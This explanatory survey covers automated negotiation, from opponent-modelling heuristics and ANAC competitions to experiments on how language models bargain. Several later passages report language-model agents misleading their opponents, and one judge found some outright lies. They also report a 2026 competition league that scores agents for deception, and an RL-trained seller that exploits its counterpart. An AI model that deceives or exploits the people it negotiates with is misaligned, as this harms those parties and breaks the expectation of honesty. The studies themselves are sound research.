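When a deal covers several issues, an agent has to decide what to concede as well as how much. It can learn about its opponent's preferences from the offers it receives.

Suppose a seller of computing time prefers a late start and a long contract, but the buyer does not know which matters more to the seller. The buyer considers two possibilities equally likely. In one, the start date accounts for 80 percent of the seller's utility and the contract length for 20 percent. In the other, the weights are reversed. The seller opens by asking for a late start and a long contract, then accepts a short contract but still insists on a late start.

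Conceding on contract length lowers the seller's utility by 0.2 if the start date matters more to the seller, and by 0.8 if the contract length does. A Bayesian method needs an assumption about how the seller chooses its concessions. If the buyer assumes that the seller is four times as likely to concede on the issue that matters less to it as on the other, then seeing this concession raises the buyer's probability that the start date matters more from 50 to 80 percent.

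A frequency method instead counts how often each option appears in the opponent's offers. If the seller asks for a late start in nine of its first ten offers but keeps changing the contract length, the program infers that the start date matters more to the seller. It also assumes that the seller prefers the options it proposes most often. This method requires less computation than a Bayesian method and doesn't need a list of possible opponent types.

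An agent can estimate some of what Zeuthen's rule requires it to know about its opponent, but the opponent's offers reveal much more about how it ranks the possible deals than about what it would get without one. Suppose the buyer estimates that the seller's own proposal is worth 0.8 to the seller and the buyer's proposal is worth 0.5. If the seller gets nothing without a deal, its willingness to risk conflict is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. If it has a fallback worth 0.4, its gains from the two proposals are 0.4 and 0.1, and its willingness to risk conflict doubles to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The buyer can therefore be wrong about who should concede even if it predicts the seller's preferences among deals perfectly.

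An agent can use the estimates without knowing the fallback. A concession curve sets how much utility the agent demands, and its model of the opponent helps it choose among the deals that provide that much. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, credit Koen Hindriks and Dmytro Tykhonov with a Bayesian version of this approach, in which the agent learns how much its opponent values each issue and option, then looks for a Pareto-efficient offer that meets its own target.

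Both methods assume that an opponent asks for what it wants and gives up what it values least. An opponent that knows this can insist on something it does not care about and later give that up in exchange for something it wants.

### The negotiating agents competition

Researchers have compared such agents since 2010 in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). Each agent knows its own utility function but not its opponent's, and plays many opponents in a round-robin tournament. The agent ChargingBoul competed in a 2022 league that measured both an agent's own utility and the two agents' combined utility (*ChargingBoul*, 2025).

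Many of these tournaments use the stacked alternating offers protocol, in which the agents reach a deal once everyone except the proposer has accepted the latest offer. With two agents, they take turns as in Rubinstein's model, but either agent can also leave the talks, and there is usually a deadline.

*Automated Configuration and Usage of Strategy Portfolios for Bargaining* (Renting, Hoos and Jonker, 2022) uses a 60-second deadline. The agents may take different amounts of time to reply, so they cannot easily tell who will make the last offer, which they would need to know to reason backwards from the last round.

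Most agents in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), including the winners, have been rule-based, according to *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024). In 2025, 42 teams took part, according to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*. In the main league, one agent negotiated with several others in sequence, and the value of each deal could depend on its other deals. For example, a buyer that wants exactly 10 units and has bought 6 from the first seller needs 4 more from the others.

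Planning ahead quickly becomes expensive. With five sellers and 21 possible results from each negotiation, there are more than four million combinations. The two joint winners dealt with this differently:

- RUFL built a tree of possible future deals, estimated how likely each was, and stopped the search at a fixed depth to save time.
- SAC Agent ignored future deals. It used a time-dependent concession strategy and chose how fast to concede by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring.

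Both winners scored 0.399, so looking ahead gave RUFL no overall advantage over a well-chosen concession curve. The organisers also used bargaining theory to judge deals, by measuring how far agreements were from the Nash solution, but neither winner used the theory to choose its offers.

In ANAC's supply-chain league, agents run simulated factories and negotiate with many suppliers and customers at once. In 2025, for the second year in a row, the winners relied more on task-specific rules than on complex models of their opponents. The winner of the more complex track based its minimum prices on expected production and storage costs.

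The main league of ANAC's 2026 competition, which ended in August, rewarded agents both for the deal they reached and for how well they misled their opponent, according to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)* (2026). This scoring tests the weakness of models that take an opponent's offers at face value. ANAC (2026) plans to hold the next competition in Kyoto in August 2027, with a new league in which an agent and a person negotiate as a team against a third party.

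### Freight rates and software modules

Zeuthen's name and his ban on retracting offers also appear in more specialised programs. In 2026, the organisation behind AAMAS, a leading conference on autonomous agents, gave Rosenschein and Zlotkin an influential paper award for *Rules of Encounter* (AAMAS, 2026). But recent programs that use concession logic follow Zeuthen only loosely.

Nguyen and colleagues designed a program for freight brokers, who negotiate with trucking companies over the price of carrying a load. The broker's pricing system sets a minimum and a target price, and the program raises its offer from the minimum to the target along the curve of Faratin and colleagues. It calculates the curve's parameter β by dividing 3 by the percentage gap between the two prices. If the minimum is $2,000 and the target is $2,020, the gap is 1 percent and β is 3, so the program has covered 79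 percent of the gap halfway through the talks. If the target is $2,150, β is 0.4 and the program has covered only 18 percent of the gap by then.

The target can change during the talks, for example when fuel prices move, and recalculating the curve could then lower the program's offer. Suppose the minimum is $2,000, the target is $2,060 and the program has offered $2,030 in round 5 of 10. If the target falls to $2,040, the new curve gives only $2,028.46 for round 6. To avoid retracting its offer, the program uses the amount for the first round on the new curve that gives at least $2,030. That is round 7, so it offers $2,031.53. If the target falls below $2,030, the program repeats its last offer.

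The program follows a version of the monotonic concession rule, but not Zeuthen's rule for who concedes. Its concessions depend on the broker's prices and the number of rounds so far. It never estimates what the trucking company would lose without a deal.

Nguyen and colleagues compared five strategies in 105,000 simulated negotiations over invented loads. Savings in the table are the fraction of its price range that the broker saved when there was a deal. The last column is this fraction multiplied by the agreement rate, so a failed negotiation counts as zero savings.

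| Strategy | Agreement rate | Savings per deal | Savings per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn curve | 66.0% | 0.722 | 0.477 |
| Steady curve | 68.4% | 0.691 | 0.473 |
| Conciliatory curve | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.460 |
| Imitation with occasional concessions | 66.5% | 0.695 | 0.462 |
| New method | 65.1% | 0.690 | 0.449 |

The new method never retracted an offer, while the three fixed curves sometimes did. But it had the lowest agreement rate and the lowest savings per negotiation. Nguyen and colleagues say that its agreement rate of 68.4 percent was the highest of all the strategies when the price range was narrow. This conflicts with their finding that the fixed curves performed about the same in every price range, because one of those curves, the conciliatory one, had an overall agreement rate of 72.3 percent. The case for the new method therefore depends on how much a retracted offer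 would damage the broker's relationship with a trucking company, which the simulations did not measure.

*A Multi-Agent Consensus Protocol for Stable Software Remodularization* claims a closer connection to Zeuthen for its module-regrouping protocol. One agent tries to keep modules in their existing groups (stability), and the other tries to group closely related modules together (cohesion). The first agent makes all the proposals. It judges how small a concession is by the stability lost for each unit of cohesion gained, and the other agent accepts any improvement that keeps stability above a fixed minimum.

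The same agent always concedes, so the protocol does not need to settle Zeuthen's main question of which side should concede next. The agents do not compare their willingness to risk conflict, and the result need not be the deal with the largest Nash product. In a test on 113 modules, the protocol made six moves under loose limits and reached a cohesion of 0.598 and a stability of 0.917. A strict limit stopped it after three moves, with a cohesion of 0.592 and a stability of 0.958. If both agents get zero without a deal, the Nash product is 0.548 for the six-move result and 0.567 for the three-move result, so Zeuthen's strategy could not have ended at the six-move result.

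### How well heuristics hold up

The main argument for heuristics is that they need little information. A contract with ten issues and five options for each has almost 10 million possible deals. An agent with a concession curve can search them using only its own utility function and a clock, while an agent that calculates an equilibrium also needs information about its opponent's payoffs or possible types.

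The best heuristic depends on the opponent. In the freight simulations, agents using the stubborn or steady curves never reached a deal with a trucking company that conceded very little and left early, while the imitator with occasional concessions succeeded 26 percent of the time. Against companies that opened with a very high price and then conceded slowly, the imitator succeeded only 6.5 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the conciliatory curve.

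Renting and colleagues built an agent that chooses among four strategies according to the opponent and the negotiation problem. On problems and opponents outside its training set, choosing the best strategy every time would have raised its average utility by 13 percent over always using the strategy that did best in training. The agent itself won a simulated tournament by 5.6 percent, after learning about opponents it met repeatedly.

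Those opponents did not redesign their strategies in response, and a heuristic may fail when opponents do. The stubborn buyer in the earlier example offers $100 in round 10. A seller that knows the buyer's formula can wait for that offer and take the buyer's entire gain. The buyer could cap its offers at $75, but it would then lose every deal with a seller whose costs were above $75. Zlotkin and Rosenschein wanted to avoid this weakness, so they looked for strategies that remain safe even if everyone knows them.

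Heuristics can still have limited guarantees. If two agents follow concession curves with the same deadline and some price is acceptable to both, their offers must meet by that deadline. *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, by Sierra, Faratin and Jennings, presents initial proofs about when negotiations converge. An agent can still be exploited in a negotiation that converges, as the buyer who ends up paying $100 is.

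ANAC results suggest how quickly newer agents can overtake a good heuristic. The competition publishes every agent's code, so new entrants can study earlier winners. Aydoğan and colleagues report that from 2020 every finalist in the supply-chain league could outperform the previous year's winner. This pattern began to weaken in 2025, when the 2024 winner of the simpler track again had the highest score and only one agent beat the 2024 winner of the other track. The earlier turnover may reflect general improvement as well as deliberate attempts to exploit known agents.

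An equilibrium strategy can fail because the opponent may not follow the same equilibrium. The two agents could then reject each other's offers forever, like the programs that expected prices of $60 and $80. The margin that Kraus and colleagues added to their agent allows for small differences of this kind, but a designer must still choose its size.

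## How people and language models bargain when theory gives a prediction

People rarely divide money as Rubinstein's model predicts, even in laboratories where experimenters control the cost of delay. Charging each player a fixed cost per round tests the model most sharply, because it predicts that the player with the lower cost will get almost everything. Experimenters tried equal and unequal costs with no limit on the number of rounds, and compared the equilibrium with models based on fairness norms. The agreements, first offers and length of the talks gave the equilibrium only limited support.

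Discounting also leads to behaviour that the theory rules out. In 1989 the economists Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth reported that people often refused an offer and then asked for a share worth less to them. For example, someone might refuse $4 out of $10 and then ask for $6 after a delay has cut the value of each dollar to 60 cents, which makes the $6 worth $3.60. A player who cared only about money would have taken the $4, but one who resents getting less than half might not.

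*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2020 study of more than 25 million negotiations on eBay, where buyers and sellers take turns making offers. More patient buyers paid lower prices, which supports the idea that patience helps in bargaining, and experienced traders captured more of the surplus. Sellers lowered their prices and buyers raised their offers as the talks went on, which fits models with private information better than Rubinstein's model, which predicts immediate agreement.

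People come closer to equilibrium when they rank outcomes instead of dividing money. Hazon, Erlich and colleagues (2024), in *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences*, tested 150 people on a protocol in which two players take turns proposing an outcome from a short list. Each outcome can be proposed only once, and if the players reject all but one, the remaining outcome becomes the deal.

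Suppose two people are choosing a day for a meeting, from Monday to Saturday. The first wants it as early as possible. The second likes Saturday best, then Thursday, Friday, Monday, Wednesday and Tuesday. If the first person makes the first proposal, they can refuse two offers before the last round and so avoid Friday and Saturday. The second can refuse three and so avoid Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. This leaves Thursday as the equilibrium outcome.

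In ten such problems, people tended to reach the equilibrium outcome without following the equilibrium strategy closely. This may be because, as in the meeting example, each person can do their part by never proposing or accepting their lowest-ranked days, which doesn't require knowing the other's ranking. A program that played the equilibrium strategy did significantly better than the human negotiators, unlike the first version of the fishing-dispute agent, which often failed to reach a deal with people.

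### Patience, delay and the first offer

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play the same negotiation hundreds of times under controlled conditions. Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. Of the language-model experiments described here, only theirs compares the split with an equilibrium based on patience. It also measures efficiency.

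A seller can make a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for $60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment, but only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and each knows the other's discount factor. Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on this problem, the most capable of which were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself 240 times, covering high and low demand, each side moving first, and four pairs of discount factors.

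The models' buyers got more of the surplus when they were more patient than the seller, but the effect was smaller than theory predicts. When the discount factors were 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 13 percent, but the models' buyers got 40 percent. With the discount factors reversed, the equilibrium share was 91 percent and the buyers got 71 percent. The buyers' share rose by 31 percentage points instead of the predicted 78.

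Buyers got 54.1 percent of the surplus when they made the first offer and 52.8 percent when they didn't, so proposing first hardly helped. If both sides had known the demand, Rubinstein's formula would predict an advantage of about 8 percentage points, averaged across the four pairs of discount factors.

Patience accounted for 14 percent of the variation in the buyer's share, while demand, the order of moves and the capability of the model together accounted for less than 2 percent. Most of the variation had other sources, including the company that made the model. Buyers got an average of 40 percent when both sides used the same OpenAI model, 50 percent with Google's models and 70 percent with Alibaba's. The equilibrium does not predict these differences, because all the models had the same payoffs and information.

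The models agreed in 98.9 percent of negotiations and obtained 95.4 percent of the possible surplus before discounting. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, and only 66.2 percent of the surplus remained after discounting. That loss depends on discount factors that existed only in the prompt. Models exchange offers within seconds, and few real deals lose 10 to 60 percent of their value in that time. Liang and Xu therefore treat the discounted figure as a stress test.

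More capable models did not finish bargaining in fewer rounds. The top model from each company took 3.25 rounds on average, and the weakest took 2.75. Qwen3-Max obtained 98.7 percent of the surplus before discounting but only 50.8 percent afterwards, because it took 3.75 rounds. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason shortened its negotiations without changing the split.

Liang and Xu attribute the delay to sellers' opening offers. In equilibrium, a seller that moves first makes an offer that a buyer with high demand accepts at once. Models acting as sellers instead proposed an average of 60.5 units, which was about midway between the two levels of demand and wrong for both. Buyers that moved first asked for quantities close to their true demand, averaging 77.8 units when it was high and 41.6 when it was low. However, the talks lasted just as long when the buyer moved first, so sellers' opening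 offers cannot fully explain the delay.

When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the prompt, the talks lengthened from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, so the models took some account of the cost of delay. The ten-round limit was then the only pressure to agree. If both sides knew the demand, the agent entitled to make the tenth offer should get the whole surplus. But the split still depended on which company had made the model, and the companies ranked in the same order as before.

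### What models reveal about their valuations

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Rationalis?* that people negotiating a house sale split the surplus equally, while models often gave most of it to the buyer. The asking price was $240,000. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000, but neither knew the other's limit. Four small OpenAI models each played both sides of 100 negotiations, and the results for people came from an earlier experiment. The two sides could write freely in one version and exchanged only prices in the other. The table gives median sale prices.

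| Negotiators | Free text | Prices only |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |

The experiment tests the split under private information, without stated discount factors. Sellers often disclosed their lowest price early, against their instructions. Removing the text did not solve this, because a seller could still reveal its limit by offering it.

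Shah and colleagues then varied each side's time pressure and its best alternative to a deal. The stronger side should do at least as well as before, but o4-mini's median price was higher when the buyer was in the stronger position ($235,000) than when the seller was ($226,300). GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six situations when the prompt included details of the house and neighbourhood.

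Newer models are better at hiding their price limits but still don't profit from knowing their opponent's. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested five models on ten cheap goods such as rice and soap. For up to six rounds, both agents send a message and name a price at the same time. If the prices are compatible, they trade at the midpoint, as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's game. Each model played both sides of 80 negotiations in each of four conditions, 1,600 in total.

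In some conditions both agents know each other's limit, and in others one or both know only a range for it. For rice, the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's is between $2.10 and $3.00. Both sides could therefore always accept a price of $2.10, so the obstacle to efficient trade that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified does not arise. In every condition, at least 97.5 percent of the talks ended in a deal. The benchmark is the Nash solution, which here splits the surplus equally. The table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus, counting failed talks as zero.

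| Model | Both informed | Only seller informed | Only buyer informed | Neither informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 35% | 40% |

In theories of similar games, an informed agent takes most of the surplus from an uninformed one, but all five models showed the reverse. Uninformed agents opened with a price beyond their opponent's true limit in about two thirds of negotiations, compared with 5 to 7 percent when both limits were known. The informed agent could see that it would lose money at such a price but still conceded more than when both sides were informed, so its opponent's ignorance had an effect similar to committing to a tough position.

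GPT-5.2, one of the five models in the experiment, also judged the informed agents' honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full openness). The agents' average scores ranged from 1.0 to 1.3, which means they mostly misled their opponents without lying outright. A second judge model found more outright lies but ranked the experiments in almost the same order. The deception did not get the informed agents a better price.

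When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations, uninformed buyers lost about half of their advantage and uninformed sellers kept most of theirs. The prices the agents named therefore mattered more than their messages. The result may depend on the ranges the agents believed possible, which the experiment did not vary separately. Each model also bargained only with itself, so a weakness shared by both sides would be hard to detect.

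### Inferring an opponent's hidden type

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoid that problem by having models bargain with a program whose rules the experimenters know. In their test, TERMS-Bench, the program has a hidden reservation value, urgency and attitude, and fixed formulas determine when it accepts and how far it concedes. A language model puts the program's decisions into words but doesn't influence them. The two sides take turns making offers and may not retract a concession, as in the monotonic concession protocol.

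The experimenters can calculate the best possible strategy against this program. In every round, they also ask the model to estimate the program's hidden type, so the test measures how well the model infers the type as well as how much surplus it captures. Each of 13 models played 1,800 negotiations, and in a third of these no price was acceptable to both sides. The table covers the negotiations in which a deal was possible. It also includes a simple program that moves 30 percent of the way to its limit with every offer.

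| Agent | Deals reached | Share of surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% |
| Simple program | 99.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% |

The deal rate is a poor measure of how well an agent bargains, since Doubao closed the most deals of any model but captured far less surplus than Claude Opus 4.6. Newer versions are not always better, since Claude Opus 4.7 captured less surplus than its predecessor. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models than any in the table, so these figures may not describe the best current bargainers.

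Accurate beliefs did not reliably lead to better deals. Grok 4.20 estimated the program's type most accurately but captured only 60.1 percent of the surplus. Zhang and colleagues also gave some models the exact probabilities given by Bayes' rule. This closed 18 percent of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and the best possible strategy, but only 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Telling Opus 4.7 the program's true type closed its gap completely, so its main weakness was deciding what to offer while still unsure of the type.

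In some versions, the program's wording reflected its true attitude, and in others it revealed little. All 13 models captured less surplus when the messages were informative, although a good bargainer should gain from the extra information. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the models to concede too much.

### Opening demands

When every model bargains with every other, the ones that open with extreme demands can do best. Bergemann and colleagues ran such a tournament with DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each of the 25 pairings of buyer and seller negotiated over the same 600 products, or 15,000 negotiations in all. The seller posted a price, and the two sides then took turns for up to ten rounds without knowing each other's limits. Because there was no discounting, the tournament tests how well agents capture surplus and find worthwhile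 deals, but not whether they divide the surplus according to patience.

OpenAI's o3 got the largest share of the surplus in both roles, 77.0 percent as a seller and 47.2 percent as a buyer. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded quickly enough to close 95.6 percent of the possible deals. Although Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, it closed the fewest deals of any buyer, 86.4 percent, and got only 24.3 percent of the surplus.

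Sellers always made the first offer and usually got more than half of the surplus, but moving first did not guarantee an advantage. The seller got 51.5 percent when DeepSeek-V3 bargained with itself and 67.7 percent when o3 did. The advantage seems to come from using the first offer to set an extreme starting point. Rubinstein's first-mover advantage, which was almost absent from the supply-chain experiment, arises instead because the responder loses value by waiting to make a counteroffer.

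Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models, the 8-billion and 14-billion parameter versions of Qwen3. They first trained the models to imitate negotiations by DeepSeek-R1, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. They then used reinforcement learning with GPT-4.1 as the opponent, which restored the deal rate but lost some of the gain in surplus. The reward did not distinguish between walking away from a bad deal and accepting one, so the training gave the models little reason to be selective.

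### Agreements that waste gains from trade

An equal split can be inefficient when the agents value things differently. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested this with two small Meta models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. The study's message formats fit Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Neither standard ensures that a negotiation has a good outcome.

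Two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. In the basic version, the first agent values each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, and the second values them the other way round. If each takes all of the good it prefers, both get 200. If they split both goods equally, each gets 150, so the total is 75 percent of the maximum, and the Nash product falls from 40,000 to 22,500.

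Albayaydh and Zhao ran 180 negotiations, 30 for each model under each of three conditions. When the agents could negotiate freely, successful deals achieved about 75 to 76 percent of the possible total, roughly what an equal split of both goods would give in the basic version. A fixed message format raised this to 84 percent for Llama 4 Scout but left Llama 3.1 at 76 percent. Adding software that checked each message for rule violations gave 83 percent for Llama 4 Scout and 78 percent for Llama 3.1, with more consistent results.

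The experiment measures efficiency and the deal rate. It has no discounting and doesn't test Rubinstein's split. The deal rate was hard to measure in free text. In an early run, Llama 3.1's measured rate was 70 percent because the software missed agreements that the agents had worded unexpectedly. The rate was 90 percent in a new run with better software, and reading the remaining failures raised the estimate to about 97 percent. With the fixed format, both models always reached a deal.

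### How much depends on the prompt

The wording of a prompt can matter more than the bargaining position it describes. In the house sale, GPT-4.1-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six situations when the prompt gave only the agents' limits, alternatives and time pressure. Adding details of the house and comparable properties raised the median by $5,000 to $8,800, although the limits stayed the same. Changing which side was stronger moved the median by at most $3,800.

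A company can also choose what discount factor to give its agent. Liang and Xu tested whether a company whose real discount factor is 0.9 should give its agent that figure. All nine models did best on average as sellers with the true figure. As buyers, five of the nine did better with a lower one, which both agents could see, although in Rubinstein's model a lower discount factor never helps an agent. Liang and Xu chose the best of three settings after seeing the results, so they probably overstate how much a company would gain from choosing the figure.

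When the company's real discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did best as sellers with a prompt that gave it as 0.9, as the theory would suggest. Liang and Xu kept the other agent's stated patience fixed. If both companies could choose these numbers, each would have a reason to exaggerate, and the numbers would no longer be evidence of the real cost of delay.

Prompts also complicate comparisons between experiments. Bergemann and colleagues told every agent to open aggressively and make smaller concessions over time, so their tournament measures both how models bargain by default and how well they follow that advice. Liang and Xu gave the agents the payoffs and the rules but no advice on strategy. Removing text from their negotiations raised the buyer's share from 42 to 51 percent for GPT-5-mini but did not detectably change it for GPT-5.2.

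### What a departure from equilibrium shows

An agent may be right to depart from equilibrium, because equilibrium play is a best reply only to an opponent that also plays the equilibrium. Suppose a buyer with a discount factor of 0.9 proposes first to a seller with a discount factor of 0.4. With complete information, Rubinstein's formula gives the buyer 94 percent. But if the seller always refuses less than 29 percent, the buyer's best reply is to offer 29 percent at once and keep 71. Buyers also got 71 percent on average in the supply-chain experiment with these discount factors. They may have asked for too little, or they may have adapted correctly to stubborn sellers.

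The seller's refusals look like an error because 29 percent a round later is worth less than 12 percent now, but a seller known to refuse such offers gets 29 percent, while one that plays the equilibrium gets 6 percent. We therefore can't tell from the average split which agent bargained badly, or whether either did. This is even harder when there are several equilibria, as is common with private information, because two agents may depart from the one the researchers used as a benchmark while following another.

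An agent that accepts a deal worth less to it than no deal has made a mistake, whoever its opponent is. In the supply-chain experiment, the weakest model from each company took part in such deals in 19.2 percent of negotiations on average, while the top models never did when they bargained with themselves. But even a model that usually avoids such deals may accept one under pressure. In the tournament, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5 percent of the time when the buyer was o3 and no worthwhile deal existed.

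Delay is harder to judge because it leaves the pair worse off than reaching the same deal at once, but each agent may have had a good reason to wait for more information or a better offer. TERMS-Bench gives a clearer measure of individual skill because its benchmark is the best reply to the program the model actually faces. However, it only tests how well a model can take advantage of a fixed opponent, so it doesn't show how easy the model is to exploit.

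Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen3-8B seller to maximise its profit against an untrained copy of the same model. With one training method, the average price rose above the most the buyer should have been willing to pay, so the buyer lost money on the average deal. When they trained both sides together, the result favoured sellers, and the two sides closed fewer deals than untrained models did. The seller trained against a fixed opponent had learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, but training both sides did not lead them to an efficient equilibrium.
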